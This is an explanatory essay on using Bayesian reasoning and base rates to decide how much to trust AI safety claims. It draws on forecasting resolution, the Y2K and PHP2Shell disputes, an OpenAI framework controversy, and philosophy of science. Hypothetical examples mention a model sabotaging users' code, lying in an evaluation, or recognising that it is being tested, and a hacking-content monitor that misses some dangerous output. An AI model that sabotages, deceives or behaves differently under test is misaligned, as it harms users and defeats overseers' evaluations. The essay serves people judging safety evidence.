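# How to weigh successes and failures when deciding whose AI safety claims to trust

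## What counts as a success or a failure of a safety claim

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system is or will be safe or dangerous, that a safeguard works, or that someone will keep a promise about safety. Most people who have to act on such claims, including regulators and buyers, cannot test the system themselves, so they rely on the claimant's record. Suppose that a source has made ten safety claims, nine right and one wrong, and now claims that a new model is safe to release. An official must decide whether to believe it. The official cannot put the chance that the new claim is right at 90 per cent from this record alone, because the estimate also depends on how common reliable sources are and on whether the ten earlier claims were scored properly.

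A safety claim can come from a person, an organisation or a machine. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, mostly make predictions, such as that systems trained in a certain way will deceive their developers or that a method of control will stop working as systems grow more capable. AI companies describe their own products and promise to handle them in certain ways. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, states that the model falls short of the company's "High" threshold for speeding up AI research and has a low propensity for misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. Automated auditors, which are AI systems that test or question another AI system to find unsafe behaviour, produce large numbers of verdicts.

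### From a record to a degree of trust

If 200 in every 1,000 sources are reliable, the odds that a source picked at random is reliable are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. These are the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looks at the individual case. They come from the base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant group. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to give the updated odds.

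odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 sources are reliable. A reliable source is right in 90 per cent of its claims (p) and an unreliable one in 60 per cent (q). After ten claims each, about 77 of the reliable sources would have exactly nine right and one wrong, and so would about 32 of the 800 unreliable ones, by luck. The official is looking at one of these 109 sources, of which 71 per cent are reliable. The formula gives the same answer, because the record is about 9.6 times as probable from a reliable source, and multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 9.6 gives 2.4 to 1. The chance that the eleventh claim is right is 81 per cent, if it resembles the first ten. If only 50 of the 1,000 sources were reliable, about 19 reliable and 38 unreliable sources would have the same record, and the official should put the chance of reliability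 at about one in three.

People tend to neglect the base rate. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) treats this error as giving too little weight to prior beliefs when new information arrives, and discusses the 1973 experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first showed it. Participants read a description of a man called Jack, who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and gave the probability that he was an engineer and not a lawyer. One group was told that the description came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that it came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. However participants interpreted the description, the odds they gave for "engineer" should have been about 5.4 times higher in the second group. Across this and four similar descriptions, the average answer was 50 per cent in the first group and 55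 per cent in the second, so the odds were only 1.2 times higher.

Benjamin and colleagues model the error by raising the prior odds to a power α, where 1 is correct reasoning and 0 ignores the prior odds entirely. The answers about Jack fit an α of roughly 0.12. An official with the same habit would give the nine-and-one source an 89 per cent chance of being reliable when 200 sources in 1,000 are reliable, and an 87 per cent chance when only 50 are. The correct figures are 71 and 34 per cent. In the model, each new result also gets full weight when it arrives and less once it becomes part of the prior, so even after years of following a source, a person's estimate of its reliability keeps swinging with the latest success or failure.

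*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay on disputes over AI-risk forecasts, argues that nobody can estimate a likelihood ratio without first working out what the world would look like if each hypothesis were true. "Reliable" therefore has to mean something definite, such as right nine times in ten on claims of this difficulty. The essay also warns against counting dependent observations twice. A patient who gets one false negative will probably get another from the same kind of test. Likewise, a theorist who was surprised by the language model GPT-4 should not lose another point for every later paper that finds another way to steer such models. For the same reason, ten safety claims that all rest on a single evaluation should count as closer to one claim than to ten.

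### Fixing the claim before scoring it

Someone has to sort the claims into right and wrong before any of this arithmetic can start. Forecasting platforms, whose users predict public events, have a lot of practice at this. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* require a question's writer to define its terms, state a date, name an authoritative source where one exists, and decide in advance how edge cases will count and what happens if the data source disappears. Metaculus discourages changes to a question once forecasting has opened, and only its administrators, not the question's writer, may declare the outcome. If that last rule applied to safety claims, a company could not decide whether it had kept its own promise.

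The guidelines also borrow a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. One of Metaculus' examples of a question that is hard to settle this way is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The remedy is to replace it with several narrow propositions that someone can check. OpenAI's statement that it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk from undiscovered jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) has the same problem, because the clairvoyant would have to ask how much is sufficient. Another claim in the same document passes, because an outsider with the test data could verify that OpenAI set a filter to catch at least 90 per cent of cybersecurity-related content.

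Ordinary words can also make a claim hard to score. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling food made from cultured animal products for under $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as "regularly" selling something, or as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to settle it. Professional care reduces such disputes but doesn't end them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8 per cent of its questions. In the paper's own system, AI agents write and resolve the questions. Of 100 questions checked by hand, 3 needed to be annulled and the automatic resolver got 4 wrong. At the 8 per cent rate, a record of ten claims has a better than even chance of containing at least one that nobody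 can score, and that rate comes from questions written to be scored, as few safety claims are.

If a claim has no deadline, only one outcome can ever be confirmed. "Systems of this kind will eventually deceive their developers" can be proved true but never false, and the reverse holds for "This safeguard will hold." *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) describes an example of the second kind from computer security. In 2024, researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP, software that runs some 70 per cent of websites. The bugs seemed impossible to exploit, so nobody fixed them, but in 2026 a team at Calif built working exploits with help from AI. Someone scoring the original judgement would have marked it right at the end of 2024 but wrong two years later.

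For claims about the distant future, *Improving judgments of existential risk* considers forecasts of short-run, verifiable events that may be precursors of the predicted long-run event. These forecasts help only if the short-run events are precursors, which is often disputed. A researcher's correct forecast of next year's test scores is little evidence for a predicted catastrophe unless the scores and the catastrophe have a common cause. The long-run claim should stay on the list as open.

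### Misses and false alarms

A safety claim can fail as a miss, by calling a dangerous thing safe, or as a false alarm, by calling a safe thing dangerous. A source with no skill can avoid every miss by warning about everything, or every false alarm by warning about nothing, so a count of failures alone leaves out a lot. The official needs to know whether the one failure in ten was a miss or a false alarm, and how many of the ten claims were warnings.

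Misses and false alarms usually trade off against each other. OpenAI uses an AI monitor to check its coding model's responses for dangerous hacking content. On a deliberately hard test set, the monitor caught 88.8 per cent of the dangerous responses, missing about one in nine. Only 24.1 per cent of the responses it flagged were dangerous, so roughly three in four flags were false alarms. OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms in order to have fewer misses.

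Some statements that sound like warnings count as neither successes nor failures. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cybersecurity capability while stating that it had no definitive evidence of this but could not rule it out. If the model proves weaker, the company will not have raised a false alarm, because it never claimed that the model was dangerous.

### Warnings that people acted on

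Many warnings take the form "this will happen unless something is done". If people then act and the harm doesn't occur, the warning may have been right and useful, or there may never have been a danger.

The classic dispute over whether a warning succeeded is about the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Older programs stored the year as two digits, and experts warned that computers would take 2000 for 1900 and that failures would cascade through power grids, telecoms and banking. Governments and firms spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, in The Conversation, counts the warning as a success, on the grounds that code reviews and preparedness exercises had shown that the damage would have been much worse without the repairs. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) counts it as a false alarm, and its method is useful because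 it looks at places that had done little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, and many small American firms were unready, yet none of them had serious trouble. Consultants at Gartner had also expected 35 per cent of the failures to come during 1999, but nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year.

The article in The Conversation replies that software patches went out worldwide and protected those who had not prepared. Quiggin had already answered a version of this argument. The official account had made safety depend on checking vast numbers of individual devices, such as lifts, and a patch written in another country does not do that checking. Shared patches may well explain part of the calm in ordinary office software, but they explain much less of it in embedded equipment. The forecast of cascading collapse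 therefore looks like a false alarm, though the narrower claim that some systems needed repair looks right.

The case of PHP2Shell, the name for the 2026 PHP flaws, is not yet settled. Whittaker judged that the world had "largely averted" a wave of mass hacks. On 22 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether it had been a real emergency or an overreaction. Failed attempts are consistent with either view, because site owners may have patched in time or the exploit may have been too difficult for most attackers. Knowing what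 happened to unpatched servers would help to show which explanation is right.

When a warning may have prevented the harm it predicted, a scorer can assess the flaw and the forecast of harm separately. Whether the flaw exists and a working exploit is possible can be checked regardless of what anyone does about it, and the PHP warning was right on that part. The forecast of harm can be checked only where people did not act. If people acted everywhere, the scorer records the forecast as untested. Counting it as a success would reward any alarmist whose audience took precautions, and counting it as a failure would penalise warnings that worked. Metaculus tries to avoid questions where a forecast could prevent the outcome it predicts, but safety researchers cannot avoid such forecasts because they usually issue warnings to change what people do.

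### One promise, two scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities, lists each capability's risks in one column and the required safeguards in the next. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the risk column describes what such models could do "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

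In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken its framework's promise of misalignment safeguards, which did not appear to be in place. OpenAI wrote that its internal monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy. It saw no evidence of such autonomy in this model but conceded that it had no robust test for it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

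The promise failed under the Midas Project's reading but held under OpenAI's, provided that the model really lacks the autonomy. Someone judging by the text in force before the release would lean towards failure, because the safeguards column has no autonomy condition and OpenAI explained its meaning only in the document that came with the model. But OpenAI's reading is not unreasonable, since the section of its framework on long-range autonomy also links a misalignment report to a model having both that ability and a High capability.

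Suppose this promise was one of the nine successes in the official's record, and a second scorer counts it as a failure. The record is now eight right and two wrong. If 200 of 1,000 sources are reliable, about 39 reliable and 97 unreliable sources would have this record, so the probability that the official is reliable falls from 71 per cent to 29 per cent. If the scorer instead leaves the promise out as unscorable, the probability is 62 per cent.

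## How much one success or one failure should change your mind

Rescoring one disputed promise cut the chance that the official's source is reliable from 71 to 29 per cent. The second scorer replaced a success, which had multiplied the odds by 1.5, with a failure, which divides them by 4, so the change divided the odds by 6.

### Comparing the two weights

The 1.5 and the 4 both follow from p and q, the shares of right claims among reliable and unreliable sources. A right claim is p/q times as probable from a reliable source as from an unreliable one. Reliable sources make wrong claims at a rate of 1 − p, and unreliable ones at the higher rate of 1 − q. So:

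odds after a success = odds before × p/q

odds after a failure = odds before ÷ ((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With p at 0.9 and q at 0.6, a success is worth 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and a failure 0.4/0.1, or 4.

A failure outweighs a success when (1 − q)/(1 − p) is greater than p/q. Multiplying both sides by q(1 − p) and rearranging gives p² − q² > p − q. Dividing both sides by p − q, which is positive, leaves p + q > 1. When p + q is below 1, a success outweighs a failure. The two carry equal weight only when p + q is exactly 1, so only then can an observer simply subtract the failures from the successes. For example, if p is 0.7 and q is 0.3, each moves the odds by a factor of 2.3.

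When p + q is above 1, the average of the two success rates is above one half, so claims of this kind usually come out right and a failure is more surprising than a success. The rule doesn't depend on the base rate of reliable sources, which sets the starting odds but not how far each result moves them.

### Routine claims and bold ones

Suppose that reliable sources are right 99 per cent of the time about routine claims, such as a developer's statement that a small update has not made its model any less safe, and that unreliable sources are right 80 per cent of the time. Each success then multiplies the odds that a source is reliable by about 1.24, and each failure divides them by 20. Since 1.24 to the 14th power is about 20, a source that fails once needs about 14 successes to return to its earlier odds.

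Now take a bold claim, such as a researcher's prediction that an untried method will reveal a model's hidden goals. Suppose that the best researchers are right about such things 20 per cent of the time and the rest 1 per cent. The two weights swap. A success counts 20 to 1 and a failure 1.24 to 1, so one breakthrough makes up for about 14 disappointments. The table shows what happens when 1,000 sources, 200 of them reliable, each make one claim. (For bold claims, "reliable" means right one time in five.)

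| Claim and result | Reliable sources | Unreliable sources | Chance that a source with this result is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, right | 198 | 640 | 23.6% |
| Routine, wrong | 2 | 160 | 1.2% |
| Bold, right | 40 | 8 | 83.3% |
| Bold, wrong | 160 | 792 | 16.8% |

The same record can raise or lower trust in a source, depending on the kind of claims it made. Nine successes and one failure raised the official's estimate from 20 to 71 per cent when p was 0.9 and q was 0.6. If the ten claims had been routine, the same record would have lowered the estimate to about 8 per cent, because a source has to be right about 14 times in 15 on such claims to keep the estimate from falling. For a researcher with one success and nine failures on bold claims, the estimate would rise from 20 to 42 per cent. Ranking these two sources by their share of right answers would put the one with the routine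 claims first, even though the official should trust it less.

The values of p and q here are invented, and estimating real ones from a handful of cases is hard. But an official can often tell whether their sum is above or below 1 by asking how often an unreliable source would get this sort of claim right.

### Predicting that nothing bad will happen

Since p can't exceed 1, a success can't multiply the odds by more than 1/q. If unreliable sources are right 98 per cent of the time, each success multiplies even an infallible source's odds by only about 1.02.

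In the 1880s, Sergeant John Finley issued 2,803 tornado forecasts, 100 predicting tornadoes and the rest predicting none, and claimed an accuracy of between 95.6 and 98.6 per cent. But according to NOAA, the American weather and oceans agency, he would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time by forecasting "no tornadoes" every time. It would take about 38 correct all-clears in a row to double the odds that a forecaster was perfect rather than someone who always said "no tornadoes". A correct tornado warning is much stronger evidence. Warnings issued at random would come true 1.8 per cent of the time, so if a skilled forecaster's warnings come true half the time, one correct warning multiplies the odds that a forecaster is skilled rather than guessing by about 28, while one false warning roughly halves them.

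The same arithmetic applies to a company that predicts, before each release, that its new model will not cause a catastrophe. Nearly all releases cause no catastrophe, whether or not the company can tell safe models from dangerous ones, so each correct prediction should raise your trust in the company very little. Correctly predicting that a particular safeguard will fail under a particular attack, when most experts expect it to hold, can justify a much larger increase in trust.

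A source's choice of what to predict can be evidence, as well as whether the prediction comes true. This can produce the odd result described in the title of McKenzie and Amin's *When wrong predictions provide more support than right ones* (2002). Imagine that tornadoes strike on 20 days in 1,000. A skilled forecaster predicts all 20 but also raises 20 false alarms. An unskilled one warns on 10 days chosen at random, and nearly all of those warnings are wrong. A false alarm is then about twice as probable from the skilled forecaster as from the unskilled one, while a correct all-clear is very slightly more probable from the unskilled one, so the false alarm is better evidence of skill.

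How much a false alarm should count against a source depends on how unskilled sources behave. If an unskilled guesser warns on half of all days, the guesser raises about 490 false alarms in 1,000 days and the skilled forecaster raises 20, so one false alarm counts about 24 to 1 against skill. Before deciding how much weight to give a false alarm about AI, an official should therefore find out whether people with little insight in that field tend to stay quiet or to warn about everything.

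### When the source states a probability

Some sources say how sure they are. Suppose one researcher gives a 90 per cent chance that a safeguard will survive a month of attacks, and another gives 60 per cent. If it survives, that result was 1.5 times (0.9/0.6) as probable under the first forecast as under the second. If it breaks, that result was 4 times (0.4/0.1) as probable under the second forecast as under the first. These weights are calculated as before, with the stated probabilities in place of p and q.

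The bolder researcher, who said 90 per cent, therefore gains a little from a success and loses a lot from a failure. Suppose the two give the same forecasts for ten unrelated safeguards. If eight survive, the record favours the bolder researcher by 1.6 to 1. If seven survive, it favours the cautious one, who said 60 per cent, by 3.7 to 1. The record favours the bolder researcher only when more than about 77 per cent of the safeguards survive. A single broken safeguard doesn't show that the cautious researcher is wrong, since a forecast of 60 per cent means expecting four in ten to break.

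The penalty for a failure grows quickly as a forecast approaches certainty. Compared with a source that said 90 per cent, one that said 99 per cent gains a factor of 1.1 from a success and loses a factor of 10 from a failure. A source that said 100 per cent gave failure no chance, so if one occurs, an observer who takes that number literally can't restore trust in the source, however many successes follow. Flat assurances such as "the model is safe" are hard to score this way. One official may read that as a 99 per cent forecast and another as 80 per cent, and if the model proves dangerous, they'll disagree twentyfold about how probable the company had said that outcome was. Asking the company for a number in advance removes the ambiguity.

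This kind of comparison ranks two sources without showing that either is reliable. If only three in ten safeguards survive, the researcher who said 60 per cent does much better than the other but still predicted twice the actual survival rate.

### Why the expected change is zero

Failures on routine claims are rare enough to balance their larger effect on trust, though it may seem unfair that one failure cancels out 14 successes. In the table above, 838 of the 1,000 sources get the routine claim right, and the official's estimate for each rises by 3.6 percentage points, from 20% to 23.6%. The other 162 get it wrong, and the estimate for each falls by 18.8 points. Multiplying 0.838 by 3.6 gives about 3.0, and so does multiplying 0.162 by 18.8, so before anyone sees the result, the average change is zero.

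Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives this from the rules of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that the source is reliable and E the event that its claim proves right. H can be true together with E or together with not-E, so

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible later estimates, each weighted by its probability, and it must equal the present estimate. According to LessWrong's entry on *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, statisticians also call this principle the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations.

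Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. They took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they took a good life as proof too, because witches pretend to be virtuous. A critic can make the same mistake about AI. The critic may hold that a model's bad behaviour in tests shows bad aims, and that good behaviour is weak evidence of safety because a deceptive model would behave well too. But the critic can't also count the good behaviour as evidence of bad aims. If bad behaviour would raise the probability of bad aims, good behaviour must lower it, if only slightly.

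The rule also applies to trust people expect to have later. If an official is sure they will trust a company more after its next evaluation, whatever the result, they should already trust it more. A company also can't raise a careful official's trust, on average, by arranging a series of easy tests.

The average change is zero only for someone who doesn't know which kind of source this is. After one routine claim, the official's estimate averages 23.4 per cent for the reliable sources in the example and 19.1 per cent for the unreliable ones. After one bold claim, the averages are 30.1 and 17.5 per cent. Bold claims separate the two groups better in this example, even though most of them fail, so a reliable source that wants recognition has good reason to make some, and an official has good reason to ask for them.

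### When the score itself is wrong

All the weights so far assume that every outcome is scored correctly. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of successes and 5 per cent of failures get the wrong score. That is close to the 4 per cent error rate that Bosse and colleagues found when they checked an automatic resolver by hand.

A reliable source can now get a failure on its record in two ways. It can fail, which has a 1 per cent probability, and be scored correctly, or it can succeed and be wrongly scored as a failure. The probability of a recorded failure is therefore 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.9 per cent. Of every 12 reliable sources with a recorded failure, about 10 actually succeeded. For an unreliable source, the probability of a recorded failure is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 23 per cent. Dividing 23 by 5.9 gives 3.9, so a recorded failure now favours the conclusion that the source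 is unreliable by 3.9 to 1, down from 20 to 1.

| Outcomes with the wrong score | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Successes needed to offset one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 20 | 14 |
| 1% | 1.23 | 10.4 | 11 |
| 5% | 1.22 | 3.9 | 7 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 2.4 | 5 |

The weight of a success hardly changes, because successes are common and a few wrongly recorded ones make little difference. For bold claims, scoring errors weaken the evidence from successes instead. With the same 5 per cent error rate, a recorded breakthrough counts 3.9 to 1 rather than 20 to 1, because most of the breakthroughs credited to weaker researchers would be scoring errors.

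Scoring errors also limit how much one result can count, whatever p and q are. If a share e of outcomes is scored wrongly, no single recorded result can shift the odds by more than a factor of (1 − e)/e. At an error rate of 5 per cent, that is a factor of 19.

The direction of scoring errors also matters. If scorers miss 5 per cent of real failures but never record a success as a failure, a recorded failure on a routine claim keeps its full weight of 20 to 1. It loses weight when scorers mark successes as failures, so checking a recorded failure is very useful. If a second scorer, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, also finds a failure, the weight rises back to about 16 to 1. A second scorer who relied on the same news report as the first would add much less.

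### Popper and the single counterexample

The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on the most extreme form of this asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no number of observations can prove a universal law, but one genuine counter-instance refutes it. For example, a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, however many white swans people have seen.

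In the p + q rule, a universal law sets p at exactly 1. The failure rate 1 − p is then zero, so a single failure reduces the odds to zero, while a success multiplies them by no more than 1/q. Popper would not have put it this way, because in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) he denied that successful predictions establish a theory as true or "even as merely 'probable'". But he did give credit for risky predictions, and only for those. A risky prediction has a low q. One example is Einstein's prediction of how far the sun would bend starlight, which physicists who accepted Newton's theory had reason to think false.

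In Popper's logic, a single counterexample refutes a theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in practice he held that one conflicting observation is never enough, since bias or a measurement error may have produced it. He accepted that nobody can disprove a theory conclusively, because its defenders can always say that the experiment was unreliable or that the conflict is only apparent. But he thought that people who insist on strict disproof will never learn from experience. He compared the decision to accept an observation to a jury's verdict, which follows agreed rules and which a court can later quash. The scores in a source's record are likewise decisions made under agreed rules that can later be overturned.

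How much a failed safety prediction should change your mind depends largely on how universal the prediction was. If a company says that no prompt can get past its filter, one confirmed jailbreak refutes the claim, even if the filter stopped thousands of other prompts. If the company says that the filter stops 99 per cent of attacks, one jailbreak is to be expected. "This source is reliable" is a claim of the second kind, because a reliable source is one that is usually right. A failure can therefore make it improbable that a source is reliable, as the 20 to 1 example shows, but can't refute the claim.

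### Finding the faulty assumption

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist writing around the start of the twentieth century, argued that a failed prediction does not by itself show that a theory is false. To derive a prediction from a theory, a physicist adds assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else, so a failure shows only that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, and argued that a person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others. Their argument is known as the Duhem-Quine thesis.

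The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two cases that show why the problem is practical. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they again kept the theory and proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until Einstein's theory of general relativity.

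A safety prediction depends on many such assumptions. Suppose a developer predicts that its model won't sabotage its users' code. The prediction may rest on a theory of how training shapes the model, but also on the belief that the tests resembled real work and that the model couldn't tell it was being tested. If the model later sabotages some code, the theory may still be sound. Similarly, the people who left PHP's bugs unrepaired in 2024 may have understood the bugs well but misjudged the attackers, who could get help from AI by 2026.

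According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper allowed scientists to blame a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption if the change led to new predictions that could fail. Astronomers could test the idea of an eighth planet, for example, by looking where it was predicted to be. He rejected changes that only protected the theory, as when Marxists blamed the survival of capitalism on counter-revolutionaries without saying who had done what, or what to expect instead. This test rules out empty excuses, but it can't show which testable explanations are true, since the proposed planet Vulcan was also testable and turned out not to exist.

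Bayes' rule can help divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and the assumptions used with it. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, applied it to a nineteenth-century case in which the moon appeared to be speeding up. Laplace seemed to have explained this from Newton's theory, until Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. The observations then contradicted the theory, provided that disturbances such as tidal friction were too small to matter. Dorling gave Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the assumption about disturbances 0.6. He also judged that only about 2 per cent of the rival theories, weighted by how plausible scientists found them, would have led anyone to expect the speeding-up without such disturbances. On these figures, the failure lowers the theory's probability from 0.9 to 0.897 and the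 assumption's from 0.6 to about 0.003.

The theory survives because its rivals did no better at predicting the result. This changes surprisingly little if the theory starts at a probability of 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9. The theory falls to 0.56 and the assumption to 0.07. When rivals did predict the result, the failure should count against the theory. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, when most other theories predicted they would rise.

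The same calculation applies to an invented example from AI safety. A researcher's theory holds that a certain training method makes models honest, but an evaluation then shows such a model lying. Before the evaluation, the theory had a 60 per cent chance of being true and the evaluation had a 90 per cent chance of being sound. A faulty evaluation would have shown lying whether or not the theory was true. If the researcher's critics had also expected honesty, and gave lying only a 2 per cent chance in a sound evaluation, the chance that the theory is true falls to 56 per cent and the chance that the evaluation was sound falls to 7 per cent. If the critics had instead given lying a 90 per cent chance, those figures become 14 per cent for the theory and 76 per cent for the evaluation.

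Some philosophers object that this only moves Duhem's problem into the choice of starting probabilities. The objection is fair, and Dorling's 2 per cent was his own estimate of what scientists of the time believed. But the calculation does draw attention to whether anyone who rejected the theory predicted the failure beforehand, which outsiders can look up.

Even when there is good reason to blame a failed prediction on an assumption rather than the theory, the failure may still count against the source that relied on that assumption. A company that said "this model is safe" vouched for its tests as well as its theory, and an official who acted on the statement was misled whichever part was wrong, so the failure should count in full. But if the company said in advance that the model was safe provided that it could not recognise the tests, and it turns out that it could, the condition was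 not met and the claim remains untested. If the company instead blames a failure afterwards on a faulty evaluation, it can predict what a repaired evaluation will find. That prediction goes into the record as a new claim, and its weight depends on how likely an unreliable source would have been to get it right.

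## Why failures weigh differently for competence and for honesty

A company that blames a failed safety claim on a faulty evaluation admits to a lack of skill. An official may suspect something worse, that the company knew its model was dangerous and said it was safe. The values of p and q differ between the two cases, as does the weight of the failure.

### Deciding which trait an outcome tests

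Suppose a developer reports finding no sabotage in tests of a model, and outsiders later catch the model sabotaging code. The failure bears on the developer's competence if its tests missed the behaviour, and on its honesty if its staff saw the behaviour and left it out of the report. A broken promise raises the same question, since a company may have been unable to keep it or may never have meant to. To judge whether an outcome is evidence about a trait, the official can ask how often sources with and without that trait would produce it. An honest developer's tests will miss a rare behaviour about as often as a dishonest developer's, so a genuine miss has a likelihood ratio near 1 for honesty and is weak evidence about it.

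People respond to both traits, though not always for good reasons. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, with advice from two sources. One source's errors were typically four times as large as the other's, and the students could see this during the first 16 rounds. They then leaned towards the more accurate adviser. Separately, they leaned towards advisers who shared their opinions on matters such as whether money is more important than most things, although those opinions had no connection with accuracy in the experiment. An official who trusts a safety researcher's forecasts because they agree about politics is making the same mistake.

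### Opposite asymmetries

In 1987 the psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston proposed that people give more weight to behaviour that is more diagnostic, meaning that it better distinguishes one kind of person from another. Competent people sometimes fail at hard tasks, but incompetent people rarely succeed at them, so a success is more diagnostic of competence than a failure is. Dishonest people often act honestly, because they usually have nothing to gain by cheating, but honest people rarely cheat. One act of cheating is therefore more diagnostic of honesty than one honest act is.

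Both asymmetries follow from the p + q rule. Even able people usually fail at hard tasks, so these are like bold claims. Ordinary occasions for honesty are like routine claims, because even dishonest people usually tell the truth. If honest people lie on 1 per cent of occasions and dishonest people on 15 per cent, it takes about 18 honest acts to offset one lie.

The pattern reverses when the test of ability is easy or the test of honesty is hard. Few dishonest companies would publish a serious flaw in their own model the week before a large sale, and some fairly honest ones would keep quiet. Publishing such a flaw is therefore much stronger evidence of honesty than an ordinary truthful statement.

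### What the experiments found

The account rests on what people expect of one another. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) reviews the early experiments. In one series, participants thought a very dishonest person would be more likely to try to act very honestly, if rewarded for it, than a very honest person would be to act very dishonestly. They also doubted that a very unintelligent person could pass for a highly intelligent one, but thought the reverse easier. Skowronski and Carlston asked how likely honest, dishonest, intelligent and stupid people were to act out of character, and found the same patterns, which were opposite for honesty and intelligence.

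*Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions* (Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov, 2013) explains both patterns by how rare people believe a behaviour to be. People see great skill and serious immorality as rare, and both changed participants' impressions more than common behaviour did. In brain scans, activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex also varied with how common participants thought a behaviour was.

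Rarity is only a rough guide, though, because behaviour that is equally rare among honest and dishonest people doesn't help tell them apart. Ziegler, McCaughey and Fiedler (2026), in *Flexible diagnosticity in person impression formation*, tested the likelihood ratio more directly. When participants were choosing someone for a job, facts relevant to that job's profile had more influence on what they looked up and what they concluded. In two further experiments, the people described were psychotherapy patients, which changed what participants expected of them, and behaviour that broke those expectations produced the strongest judgments. The weight participants gave a fact thus depended, as it should, on the question and the base rates.

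One set of experiments found neither asymmetry. Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017), in *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*, introduced students to eight fictional neighbours, one small fact at a time. A cold neighbour might blame a late bus when the bus had been on time, and an incompetent one might forget to pack warm clothes for a winter holiday. After ten facts, ratings of the mostly warm neighbours had risen by 19 points out of 100 and ratings of the mostly cold ones had fallen by 22, but chance could easily explain the difference. The results for competence were similar. When the students predicted what the neighbours would do next, past kindness influenced them more than past coldness.

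The likely reason is that everyone tells small lies. When Rusconi and colleagues asked about moderate traits and behaviour, participants in four studies thought a fair person was more likely to act unfairly than an unfair person was to act fairly. If that expectation is right, p + q is below 1 for everyday lapses, and a decent act should count for more than a lapse. So the strong asymmetry for honesty applies to serious acts. An official has good reason to treat falsified test results as a disaster for a company's credibility, but much less reason to treat an overly optimistic press release that way.

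### Slovic's asymmetry principle

The best-known evidence that trust is easier to lose than to gain comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic. He and his colleagues gave participants 45 statements about a nuclear power plant, some good and some bad, and asked how each would change their trust in its managers. Slovic reported in 1993 that the bad news had the larger effect, which he called the asymmetry principle. Eiser and White re-analysed the full data in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (2006) and found that, on a scale from −7 to +7, the average bad item lowered trust by 4.73 points and the average good item raised it by 3.07.

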